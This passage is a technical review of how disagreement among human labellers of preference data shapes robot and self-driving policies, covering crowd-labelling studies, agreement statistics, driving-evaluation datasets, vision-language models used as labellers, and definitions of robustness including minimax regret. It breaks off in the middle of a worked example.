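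The workers agreed very little in the first round, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1, below the 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues measured when they asked for personal views on hate speech. Even the majority's label often differed from the script's, but this had surprisingly little effect on the early policies. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the hidden reward.

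| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels that matched the script, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round, crowd / script | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Score up to the last round, crowd / script | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Score after the last round, crowd / script | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

On the running task, 42% of the crowd's first labels differed from the script's, yet the policy trained on the crowd's labels performed slightly better. This is the strongest evidence that a policy need not be very sensitive to who labels its training data. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because only the crowd recorded ties in the first round, and each tie counted as a mismatch without contradicting the script's preference. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd did better early on because its preferences were weaker,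 which fits the finding from B-Pref's scripts that recording close pairs as ties improves training.

Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed did not help either. Training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. Only the running score was higher, at 1.08 compared with 1.01, and that difference is within the variation between training runs. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst scores on all three tasks.

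After the last round, the crowd's policies fell behind, most of all on standing. By then the workers agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from the policies' scores that labelling becomes harder as the robot approaches the target behaviour, but from the rising agreement that choosing becomes easier. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. They could both be true if the workers had settled on a shared standard that differed from the script's, such as how natural the robot looked, but the experiment did not test this.

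A person can also disagree with a formula they wrote. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly repeated vertical loops. The person who had designed the scoring formula also labelled 1,000 pairs of simulated clips, each 1.25 seconds long. Excluding ties, the labels agreed with the formula on 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance (a kappa of roughly 0.2). Policies trained on the formula, on scripted labels and on the human labels all flew the loop on a real 220-gram drone.

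Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the formula, which misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. They also acknowledge that a viewer can't see how hard the controls are working, and that the judgement depends on the camera angle. The result shows that a policy can learn a loop from either set of labels, but not whether the loops were the same size or kept the same distance from the ground. With only one labeller, it also can't show how much people differ.

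*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to vehicles. Crowd workers labelled more than 30 tasks, including some in the driving simulator SMARTS, and policies trained on their labels were competitive with policies trained on carefully designed rewards. As with the drone, this result does not show how much room the simulated cars gave other road users.

### Close comparisons

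People label pairs of clips less reliably when the two clips are more alike. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *S-EPOA* by labelling pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated walking and running robots themselves. They grouped the pairs by the difference in hidden reward and labelled 60 pairs for each difference. Their labels matched the true ranking less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks well, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

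Mu and colleagues treat the mismatches as mistakes and simulate them with random labels in later experiments. Some mismatches may instead come from labellers following a rule. For a four-legged robot, the written instructions told labellers to consider first whether it stood upright, then its speed, then how high it held its body. A labeller who applies this order faithfully can contradict the hidden reward in the same direction every time on close pairs, and the match rate doesn't show whether they did this or guessed.

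The B-Pref tests showed that algorithms that ask about uncertain pairs tend to pick close ones. A common version fits several reward models and chooses the pairs on which they disagree most. Suppose each model's estimate is off by about 1 point. If the clips are really worth 10 and 2, all the models score the first higher, but if they are worth 10 and 9.8, the models split almost evenly. Mu and colleagues prove that, approximately, disagreement between the models rises as the true difference shrinks. In one of their tests, a scripted labeller counted a pair as too close to call if the full trajectories differed by less than 30% of the recent average score. Only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by model disagreement were far enough apart to call.

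Merk and colleagues also chose many of the drone clips because models disagreed about them, so the 60.7% agreement probably understates how often the formula would match its designer's choices on ordinary pairs of clips.

Another study asked people to judge a subtle quality, human-like movement. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot hands to do jobs such as catching objects and opening bottles. Five labellers judged 1,000 pairs of recordings in each of four rounds, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their answers and used it to adjust the policies. When the same five people evaluated the result, they preferred the adjusted policy in 35.7% of trials and the original in 13.4%, and were not sure in the remaining 50.9%. The share of "not sure" answers was high partly because Ding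 and colleagues had asked for a preference only when the difference was clear.

The adjustment also lowered the average success rate on the training tasks from 55% to 47%, even though the labels concerned only the style of the behaviour. Ding and colleagues break the preferences down by labeller for two tasks. Most but not all individual scores pointed the same way as the group's. Each labeller judged a different random sample of recordings, so some of this variation may come from differences between the recordings.

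### From walking robots to a safety boundary

In the cyclist example, strict and lenient labels match on 96% of clips, yet the resulting cars' passing distances differ by half a metre. On the running task, the crowd and the script matched on only 58% of pairs, yet the resulting robots scored within 0.05 of each other. The match rate is evidently a poor guide to the effect on the policy. The effect depends more on whether the mismatches lean one way and whether the best behaviour depends on the disputed cases. Clips of a robot that can barely stand differ in many respects, but almost any sensible way of ranking them rewards getting up.

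Metcalf and colleagues' design also removed most of the differences between workers before training began. If each worker has a 60% chance of preferring the same clip, a majority of 50 workers will prefer it about nine times in ten. Collecting that many opinions is good practice, but few driving programmes could afford to do it for every overtake. To find out how sensitive the robot is to its labellers, researchers would have to group the workers by how they tend to judge and train a separate policy on each group's labels. Neither Metcalf and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues did this.

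As in the B-Pref tests, the score can also hide differences in how a robot moves. In an example from Metcalf and colleagues, the robot trained to walk using the crowd's labels was running, since both its feet left the ground. They add that the robot trained to run may have been walking. The "walking" robot would break a safety rule that required one foot on the ground at all times, however well it scored. The example pictures show only policies trained on the crowd's labels, so they don't show whether the script's labels produced a better walk.

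The later stages of training resemble the cyclist problem more closely. A car that saves time by passing narrowly moves towards the labeller's limit, so its labellers must compare increasingly similar overtakes. In the robot experiment, the crowd's policies fell behind once their behaviour was close to the target, and the gap on standing was large. The cause is uncertain, because the policies kept training for 310,000 steps after the last labels and may have found behaviour that the reward model scored wrongly. The experiment is good evidence that robots can learn basic skills from labels that people disagree about, but only weak evidence that a trained car would keep the same distance from a cyclist whoever labelled its data.

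### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Two labellers with the same values can watch the same clip equally carefully and still disagree because they expect different things to happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is another name for preference-based training.) In the recordings, the car drives both roads without incident. The cliff road is better if the trained car can repeat that drive exactly and keep driving well afterwards, but the inland road is better if it sometimes swerves.

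Suppose the cliff road takes 6 minutes, the inland road takes 10, and both labellers consider a fall as bad as a 1,000-minute delay. The cliff road is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is below 0.4%. A labeller who estimates that chance at 0.1% counts the cliff road as 7 minutes and prefers it, while one who estimates 1% counts it as 16 minutes and chooses the inland road. If the trained car would fall 2% of the time, a car that follows the first labeller's preference takes a road equivalent to 26 minutes on average, counting the risk of a fall, instead of 10.

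Dandekar and colleagues include such expectations in the formula for a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S(A) − S(B))))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with α measuring how consistently the person chooses. S(A) adds up the advantages of the actions in clip A, with later ones discounted, rather than the reward earned during the clip. An action's advantage is how much better it should turn out than the robot's usual choice, if the robot then carries on as the labeller imagines. The score therefore depends on what the labeller imagines happening after the clip, so two people who imagine different robots can give the same clip different scores.

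An earlier theory assumed that labellers imagine perfect behaviour after the clip, but Dandekar and colleagues argue that they often shouldn't, because the robot may be unable to achieve it. Labellers should instead judge a clip by the best policy that training could actually produce from the available comparisons. In the paper's simplest example, a robot can take a safe action worth nothing, or a risky one that leads to a second choice between winning and losing. The risky action is better only if the robot will win more than half the time.

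A theorem limits the damage from a wrong belief. Let δ be the error in how a labeller values one action in one situation, compared with the ideal belief, and let γ be the discount. The loss in the trained policy's value is then at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With several such errors, δ is the largest of them. This resembles the earlier bound of 2e/(1 − γ) for errors in the reward, but δ already includes the action's later consequences. A more precise version takes into account how often each situation arises:

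loss ≤ (d₁δ₁ + d₂δ₂ + … + dₖδₖ) / (1 − γ)

Here d₁ is the share of time the trained policy spends in the first disputed situation, with later steps again counting for less. With a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.5, the simple version gives a limit of 50. If the policy spends 1% of its time in that situation, the limit falls to 0.5.

The shares in this formula describe the policy trained on the mistaken labels. If those labels lead the car to spend more time on the cliff road, the bound on the loss rises. The bound assumes that people answer without random error, that the policy follows every preference, and that it learns each situation separately. In a neural network, one wrong judgement can affect behaviour in other situations too. The proof also assumes that actions have exactly the same values under the ideal belief as under the best achievable policy.

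Dandekar and colleagues then used a simulation to test the effect of labellers' wrong beliefs. A robot crossed a grid of 49 squares to reach a goal while avoiding two cliff squares. It moved at random on a fixed share of its steps. A simulated labeller, whose belief about that share could be right or wrong, judged the robot's paths. The table shows the average return of the trained policies, where higher is better.

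| Random moves the labeller assumed | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the robot with 10% random moves, where a labeller who assumed perfect control did better than one who knew the truth. Assuming 30% random moves when there were none lowered the return by 6.2, while assuming perfect control of a robot that moved at random half the time lowered it by only 1.1. Underrating a capable robot was therefore the worse mistake in this grid, though a larger penalty for falling could reverse that.

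Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect how people label driving. Participants compared 15 pairs of simulated drives along the same route. Every drive was legal, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. For example, the car might overtake a slow car in one drive and stay behind it in the other. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 per group after attention checks and balancing.

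People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person from each group at random, the probability that the one who saw the crash gave more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other did. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

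Participants who saw the crash also wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, which supports the explanation that their beliefs had changed. But the crash may also have made them more cautious about driving in general. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. This removes careless responses but probably also many ambiguous cases, where beliefs might matter most. No policy was trained on these labels, so the study doesn't show how much a car's driving would change.

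Evidence about the car, such as how steadily it drives, can settle disagreements of this kind, but not disagreements over how much risk is acceptable. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about known limitations and showing them representative recordings of the current policy as training proceeds. They warn that selecting recordings to hide failures would manipulate the labels. Their results do not clearly show that footage of good driving makes people more lenient, since the group that saw it answered much like the group that saw no video.

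## Disagreement observed in driving data and vehicle programmes

Recordings of real traffic are a better guide than simulated walking robots to how often labellers disagree about driving, and published datasets show what happens to their conflicting labels. This evidence gives figures for the share of disputed cases, which was only assumed in the cyclist example. It does not isolate the effect of labels on behaviour, because none of these projects trained two otherwise identical vehicles on labels from different people.

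### Three researchers and 151 difficult scenes

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents FluidTest, a method for judging planners, which are policies that output the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Five labellers, three of them researchers on the project, looked at 151 rare and difficult scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. For each scene, they compared the planner's path with the one the recorded car had taken and answered yes, no or "Not Sure" to whether the planner added a threat.

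The three researchers had an overlap rate of 79.31% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145, excluding scenes with a "Not Sure" answer. The other two labellers were less consistent, apparently because they found it hard to reconstruct the car's motion from lines drawn on camera images.

Kappa removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

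Observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who give the same label, averaged over the scenes. With three labellers, all three pairs agree if the labels are unanimous, but only one pair agrees if they split two to one. Assuming the 79.31% refers to scenes on which all three labellers agreed, observed agreement is 0.7931 + 0.2069/3, or 0.862. Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. If 59% of the answers were "threat", two answers picked at random would match with probability 0.59² + 0.41², or 0.516. Kappa is then 0.346/0.484, or 0.715, in line with the published value.

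The same number of split scenes would give a much lower kappa if threats were rare. If only 10% of answers were "threat", chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would fall to 0.23. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer threats than these scenes, so a low kappa in a fleet's data would not necessarily mean that its labellers were careless. Knowing the share of split scenes, about one in five here, helps in interpreting kappa.

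Several features of the study probably raised agreement. The team removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future, which together with two other filters cut Waymo's 479 validation scenes to 151. The "Not Sure" option then removed more of the hard cases. Only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats beforehand. The other two began with noisier labels, much like those of the two outsiders, but the gap shrank once the guidance contained more worked examples. The kappa therefore partly measures how well the team taught a single strict convention, which required labellers to flag every plausible extra risk.

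Sun, Zheng and colleagues show four scenes on which people still differed. In two, some reviewers thought the road was one-way, or wide and free of oncoming traffic, so they saw no harm in the planner's drift to the left. In the other two, the path drifted towards traffic cones or onto a double yellow line, and some reviewers either missed the drift or thought it too small to matter. The paper counts both of these drifts as threats. Missing one is an easy mistake at five to seven seconds per scene. Reviewers who thought the drift too small were making a judgement about distance, much as a labeller does when setting a minimum gap beside a cyclist.

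### Counting one objection or a majority

A dataset that stores one verdict per scene needs a rule for split scenes, where labellers disagree. FluidTest's main score is the share of scenes in which a planner adds no threat. The next table shows an example with 100 scenes and about the same level of agreement as the three researchers had, but the division of the split scenes is assumed.

| Labellers who see a threat | Scenes |
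|---|---|
| All three | 49 |
| Two | 10 |
| One | 11 |
| None | 30 |

The planner scores 30% if one objection is enough to mark a scene unsafe, 41% if it takes two and 51% if it takes all three. In the published results, the planners Poutine and RAP scored 35% and 49%, and an internal planner scored 47%. The counting rule could therefore move one planner's score by more than the gap between the best and worst planners. The ranking may stay the same if every planner goes through the same process, unless one produces more scenes that divide labellers than the others do. With a fixed pass mark of 40%, however, the planner scored under all three rules would fail under the first and pass under the other two.

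The published scores come from a review by AI agents and people, not from a simple count. The agents try to identify the specific threat and check the evidence for it, and people review the cases the agents leave unresolved.

Counting any objection also makes the score depend on the number of labellers. Suppose each labeller independently has a 10% chance of flagging a scene. With three labellers, at least one flags it 27% of the time, and with ten, 65% of the time. A majority of three would flag it less than 3% of the time. Marking a training clip unsafe after one objection resembles the 90% cut-off for pooled labels, because the strictest labeller decides the label.

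### Waymo's scores out of ten

Waymo's own labellers had judged the same scenes in a different way. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. In each segment, a labeller finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. Labellers then choose three paths, usually from fewer than twelve candidates, and score each from 0 to 10.

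Under Waymo's instructions, every path starts with 10 points. A labeller takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency, and may take off more when faults combine. Near misses count as safety faults, so the deduction for one is the same as for two instances of needless braking. But each labeller decides which passes are near misses. A strict labeller might give an overtake at 1.2 metres 8 points, and a lenient one might give it 10.

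A new planner will rarely follow one of the three paths exactly, so a formula turns the labellers' scores into a Rater Feedback Score. A planner's path gets the full score of a labelled path if it stays within a set distance of it. At 40 km/h or more, the allowance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. After five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Outside the allowance, the score falls quickly:

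score = labeller's score × 0.1^(x − 1)

Here x is the distance from the labelled path divided by the allowance, calculated both sideways and lengthwise, whichever is larger. A path that is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds has an x of 1.2 and scores 6.3. The formula takes the best result from the three labelled paths, averages the results for three and five seconds, and never gives a score below 4.

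For the cyclist, this formula hides the difference between labellers. Suppose a strict labeller gives 10 points to a pass at 1.5 metres and 8 to an otherwise identical pass at 1.0 metre. A planner that passes at 1.0 metre still scores 10, as it would with a lenient labeller, because it is only half a metre from the 10-point path. The score is robust to this disagreement only because a half-metre change in the gap does not affect it. The minimum score of 4 hides other differences, since a planner that copies a path rated 2 points gets the same score as one whose path resembles none of the labelled paths.

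These scores have also been used for training. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine, whose developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning, reached 7.99, the highest result among the systems they describe. AutoVLA, a similar system rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward, though the two systems also learned from different datasets. Labellers' scores directly shaped Poutine's policy, but showing how much the labellers mattered would require training a second Poutine on another team's scores.

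Sun, Zheng and colleagues object that three labelled paths cover too few of a planner's possible actions, that scores out of ten are unreliable, and that a number does not explain what went wrong. In their labels, 40% of the paths with the highest Rater Feedback Scores still added a threat. They give three examples of perfect scores that they consider undeserved. In the first, the planner does not yield to a cyclist, although the recorded car clearly does. The path that Waymo's labellers gave 10 points does not yield either, so the two teams seem to have followed different conventions. In the second, the planner and the 10-point path both creep into a junction while the recorded car waits. In the third, the planner heads for the edge of the road on a sharp turn, and the fault in the score comes from the distance formula rather than anyone's judgement.

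The 40% figure needs careful interpretation because FluidTest's 32 kinds of threat include crawling for no reason and drifting aimlessly within a lane. Of Poutine's paths, 65% added some kind of threat, but only 17% added one in the collision group, and 33% had a fault in driving quality. FluidTest also uses the recorded car as its standard, so if that car was unusually cautious, a reasonable but bolder path may count as a threat. Waymo's recordings include both human driving and driving by its own software.

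Sun, Zheng and colleagues also argue that a reliable measure should identify the same scenes as difficult for different planners. The worst 10% of scenes by Rater Feedback Score overlapped by only 25% between Poutine and RAP, whereas 73% of the scenes with a threat for RAP also had one for Poutine. These figures are not directly comparable, because the labels flagged far more than a tenth of the 151 scenes, with 80 flagged for Poutine and 63 for RAP. Sets of that size would overlap by about 53% at random, compared with 11% for the worst tenth. When the researchers took the worst half of the scenes by Rater Feedback Score, the overlap was 70%, about the same as for their own labels. The perfect scores for doubtful paths are stronger evidence against Waymo's measure than the difference in overlap.

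### Potholes, cones and plastic bags

Some kinds of scene divide labellers far more than others. For *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to place 50 kinds of object in 29 road scenes. Three reviewers using a shared guide then listed every acceptable response for each of 1,768 images. Each response combines a speed action with a steering action, such as "slow down, nudge right".

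| Object in the road | Images | Images on which the lists differed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things, such as pedestrians and dogs | 348 | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Solid objects, such as cones and ladders | 347 | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazards, such as potholes and oil spills | 348 | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockages, such as fallen trees | 290 | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless distractions, such as shadows and plastic bags | 435 | 16.3% | 0.771 |
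| All | 1,768 | 21.5% | 0.825 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and the version used here counts overlapping lists as partial agreement. The percentages count only identical lists as agreement, so if two reviewers accept only "slow down, nudge left" and the third also accepts "slow down, keep lane", the image counts as a disagreement.

Road hazards stand out for disagreement because a driver can reasonably slow down and carry on, steer around the hazard, or stop. Reviewers often differed over how strongly to react, whether to stay in the lane, which side was safe, and whether an object that a car can drive over calls for any caution. The right response to a person standing in the lane is clearer, though reviewers still differed on a fifth of those images.

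The 380 disputed images reflect fewer than 380 separate disputes, because the same hazards recur across images. Potholes, for example, appear at three positions in each of the 29 scenes, which makes 87 images. If two reviewers consistently differed about potholes, that difference alone could account for most of the 124 disputed road hazards. Whether it did is unknown, but one would expect this pattern if the reviewers followed different conventions. A policy trained on one reviewer's labels would learn that reviewer's convention.

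Tang and colleagues settled each disputed response by discussion rather than by a fixed rule. Accepting every response on anyone's list would have adopted the most lenient view, and accepting only those on all three lists would have adopted the strictest. In the pothole example above, only the first rule would let the car slow down and drive over the hole. Discussion lets reviewers weigh the details of a scene, but the finished list does not record any objections. The reviewers also added cautious alternatives where they thought it appropriate, without ruling out the bolder response.

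The 21.5% figure could be too low for ordinary driving data. Tang and colleagues chose scenes in which a person could tell what the car should do, and a template proposed responses before people reviewed them, which may have made the answers more similar. The figure could also be too high, because potholes and fallen trees are rare in ordinary drives. The labels are used only to test models, so the paper does not show how the disagreements would affect a car trained on them.

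### Which pairs are too close to call

Researchers can also avoid visible disagreement by using one labeller, as *DriveCritic* did for its test data. Each of its 5,730 pairs compares a human driver's path with an alternative from a fixed library. The pairs come from scenes in which the human path scored poorly on a standard rule-based metric. For example, a car loses points for staying more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped vehicle.

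In *DriveCritic*, the main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a guideline along the way and discarding pairs that were too ambiguous. The author chose the human path 91.7% of the time in pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, but only 60.4% of the time in pairs that differed mainly in progress. The progress pairs are closer to the dispute between strict and lenient labellers, because the labeller often has to decide whether a slow driver was sensibly careful or merely slow. *DriveCritic* acknowledges that nobody measured whether a second labeller would have agreed.

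The researchers used simpler methods to label the 4,564 training pairs. For the 2,626 pairs of the first kind, they assumed that the human path was better. For the other 1,938, they used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which had matched the author's labels on 82% of test pairs of that kind when given instructions based on the guideline. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 218 labels of the first kind and 349 of the second, or one in eight overall, contradict what the author would have chosen. The 218 all favour the human driver's path.

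Careful people evidently also disagree about which cases are ambiguous. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, later reviewed the same pairs by hand and removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs (26%) and 967 of the 4,564 training pairs because neither path was clearly better. In a typical case, one car crept forward and the other stood still, and both were safe. The earlier project had kept the removed test pairs as clear, although two people worked on both projects.

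*DriveJudge* says GPT-4 made the labels and people checked them, whereas *DriveCritic* says its author labelled the whole test set. The two papers' results are also hard to compare. The rule-based score agreed with 41.4% of the labels in the first paper and 56.5% in the second. Removing pairs cannot fully explain the difference, because it cannot add matches, yet the score matched about 483 labels before the removal and about 487 afterwards. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a policy benefits from removing ambiguous training pairs.

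Sun, Xie and colleagues also collected accept/reject labels. People watched 10,732 segments of human driving that had done badly on some rule and said whether the driving was reasonable in context. The researchers then cut these segments into 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15.3% counted as failures. In one example, the labeller accepted a car crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck. In another, the labeller rejected a car for staying in the oncoming lane "too long", a limit left to the labeller's judgement.

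DriveJudge is a model that decides which rules should count towards the driving score in a given scene. If a labeller calls a clip reasonable but a rule gives it a low mark, the training data mark that rule as irrelevant to the scene. Suppose a tight overtake of the cyclist gets a low mark for time to collision, which measures how soon two road users would hit each other. A lenient labeller who accepts the overtake teaches the model to ignore that rule in similar scenes, while a strict labeller keeps it in force. However, the model is also instructed to treat collision rules as critical whenever other road users are visible. Sun, Xie and colleagues have so far used DriveJudge only to score recorded or planned paths, and leave its use as a training reward to future work.

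### Machine labellers lean one way too

Replacing human labellers with a model removes differences between individuals, but the model may have a strong bias. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), eleven vision-language models classified images of a simulated robot arm that had to avoid certain objects. Touching, tilting or otherwise disturbing one of those objects counted as a failure. The test contained 250 failures and 250 non-failures. The table shows five of the models.

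| Model | Failures recognised | Non-failures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

Ten of the eleven models were better at recognising non-failures than failures, and two of those never reported a failure. Only RoboBrain2.0-32B leaned towards caution. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that missing most failures is the wrong bias for a safety system, and that the models might serve as weak labellers but should not be used to define what counts as unsafe.

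The simulator settles the right answer here, so these are errors and not a defensible reading of ambiguous cases. Their effect on training can still resemble that of a convention, because they do not cancel out. Let q be the true probability that a scene of some kind is a failure. If Gemini's error rates are the same for all scenes, it gives the label "failure" with probability

0.564q + 0.048(1 − q)

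This reaches one half only when q is about 0.88. A classifier trained on Gemini's labels with a cut-off of one half would therefore accept a scene with an 80% chance of failure. With RoboBrain2.0-32B, the probability of the label "failure" is at least 64% for every scene, so the classifier would reject every scene. Symmetric random errors would not shift the cut-off. A model probably errs more on close cases than on obvious ones, so the shift would be smaller for clear failures and larger near the boundary.

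Overall accuracy can also be misleading for driving data. In *DriveJudge*'s test set, 76.7% of clips show reasonable driving. GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of clips correctly, the same result as approving every clip. On a measure of how well its scores separated good clips from bad, where guessing would score 50, it scored 48.6. Training on human labels helped substantially, and the best version of DriveJudge scored 78.9.

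Human labels can also change whether a model tends to miss threats or raise false alarms. On Poutine's paths, a version of ChatGPT found only 8% of the threats that Sun, Zheng and colleagues had recorded, but it raised no false alarms. They then trained a small Qwen model on labels that marked a scene as a threat if at least one researcher had seen a threat in it. This model found every threat in its test, but a quarter of its alarms were false. The models differ in more than their training, so this is only weak evidence that the labelling rule made the Qwen model readier to flag threats.

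Most of the trained model's remaining errors were on scenes that people also disputed. In another comparison, its accuracy rose from 72% to 100% when the three researchers left out scenes they disagreed on. The test was tiny, since a still smaller model scored 92.9%, which is what 13 right answers out of 14 would give. The result still fits the idea that a model easily learns the cases people agree on, and that its answers on disputed cases depend on whose labels it learns from.

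Models also give inconsistent preferences for reasons unrelated to safety. *DriveCritic* reports that its trained model changed its preference in 18% of pairs when the order of the two paths was swapped. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the reversals resembled random errors more than a bias towards one kind of driving.

### Accounts from Tesla's labellers

Companies seldom publish the instructions they give labellers, so workers' accounts are among the few sources. In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video for Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs banning right turns on red or U-turns. According to the original report, quoted by Quartz, these workers "would not train the system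 to adhere to those signs". Seven workers described a relaxed attitude to road rules, which one former worker called "a driver-first mentality".

Futurism describes a separate essay that a current employee in Buffalo dictated to Business Insider. The employee gave the same two examples, said that such instructions made colleagues uncomfortable, and said the aim was to make the car drive less like a "robot". These accounts all come from workers, most of them unnamed, and do not show how widely the instructions applied or how long they lasted.

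The law is clear where a sign bans turning on red, so the case is not ambiguous. If the accounts are accurate, the company chose a lenient convention and gave it to labellers as a rule. Labellers who all followed it would have a kappa of 1, even though their labels would all conflict with the law.

The report also mentions a more ordinary source of differences. One batch could include recordings from several countries, and workers had to keep track of each country's road rules. A worker who mixed them up would make systematic rather than random errors.

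The labels may not be the reason Tesla's cars ignored these signs. A car might obey a sign because of map data or a separate rule, or might turn illegally because it had imitated human drivers who did. To find out, someone would have to train the same system with and without the signs labelled and compare the number of illegal turns.

In an earlier case, a chosen tolerance clearly affected how the car behaved. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, listed the conditions for doing so, including that the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction and that every road leading into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

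Tesla's engineers had set this tolerance for rolling stops as an explicit number, so the regulator could read it and object, and Tesla could switch the feature off with a software update. A policy that had learned to roll through stops from lenient labels would contain no such number. The engineers would have had to notice the behaviour in the car's driving, then either relabel the clips and retrain the policy or add a separate rule that forced a full stop.

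## What robustness to labeller differences means and how to measure it

Engineers who call a trained car "robust" to its labellers could mean at least four things:

- Invariance: the car behaves the same whichever labelling convention the training data follow.
- Clear-case stability: it handles clear cases the same way under every convention, though ambiguous cases may vary.
- Low worst regret: whichever reasonable convention turns out to be right, the car does not do much worse than the best car by that convention.
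- Correctability: when someone deliberately changes the convention, the car's behaviour changes by a predictable amount.

On a busy road, a car can't be both invariant and correctable. If the company raises the minimum passing gap its labellers accept from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, a correctable car widens its gap, while an invariant car keeps the old one. A car that follows its labels is correctable and behaves stably in clear cases, but it isn't invariant. Invariance doesn't measure quality, since a car that passes at 1.0 metre under every labelling convention is invariant.

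Relabelling only the ambiguous cases can break clear-case stability, even though it seems like a minimal requirement. In the earlier example with a flat penalty, strict labels for gaps between 1.0 and 1.5 metres led the car to pass at 0.3 metres, which every labeller calls unsafe.

### Ignoring conventions means ignoring corrections

Suppose cyclists complain about passes at 1.0 metre, and the company tells its labellers to reject any gap under 1.5 metres. The learning algorithm receives only labels, so it cannot distinguish this correction from a change to a stricter team. A car that still passes at 1.0 metre after a change to a stricter team will also do so after the correction. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) make the same point about classifiers in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*: if relabelling could never change a prediction, the model would be "independent from the training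 data", which is undesirable.

Their experiments also show that a model can become more stable by learning less from its labels. They used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. A larger penalty made more predictions robust to relabelling but reduced accuracy. If such a model predicted a side gap, an extreme penalty would bring every weight close to zero, and the gap would hardly depend on the labels.

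Slack gives stability without this drawback. The car that passes at 2.0 metres on an empty road under both conventions would still move further out if labellers began rejecting passes closer than 2.5 metres.

Most engineers presumably want a car's behaviour to change when the company deliberately changes the labels, but not when they change by accident, for instance because a new contractor has different habits. Both kinds of change can produce identical labels, so the company has to identify the deliberate changes some other way, such as with a written rule.

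### Minimax regret

When nobody has decided which convention is right, engineers can choose the policy with the smallest worst regret. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define this for an uncertain reward in three steps. Let V(π, r) be the value of policy π under reward r, and let R be the set of rewards that might be right, here one for each reasonable convention:

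regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

worst regret(π) = max over r in R of regret(π, r)

minimax regret = min over π of worst regret(π)

Suppose the score drops by 2 points for delay with each extra half metre of gap to the cyclist. A strict labeller deducts 10 points for any gap of at least 1.0 metre but less than 1.5 metres, and a lenient labeller deducts nothing. Scores are relative to an undisputed pass at 1.0 metre.

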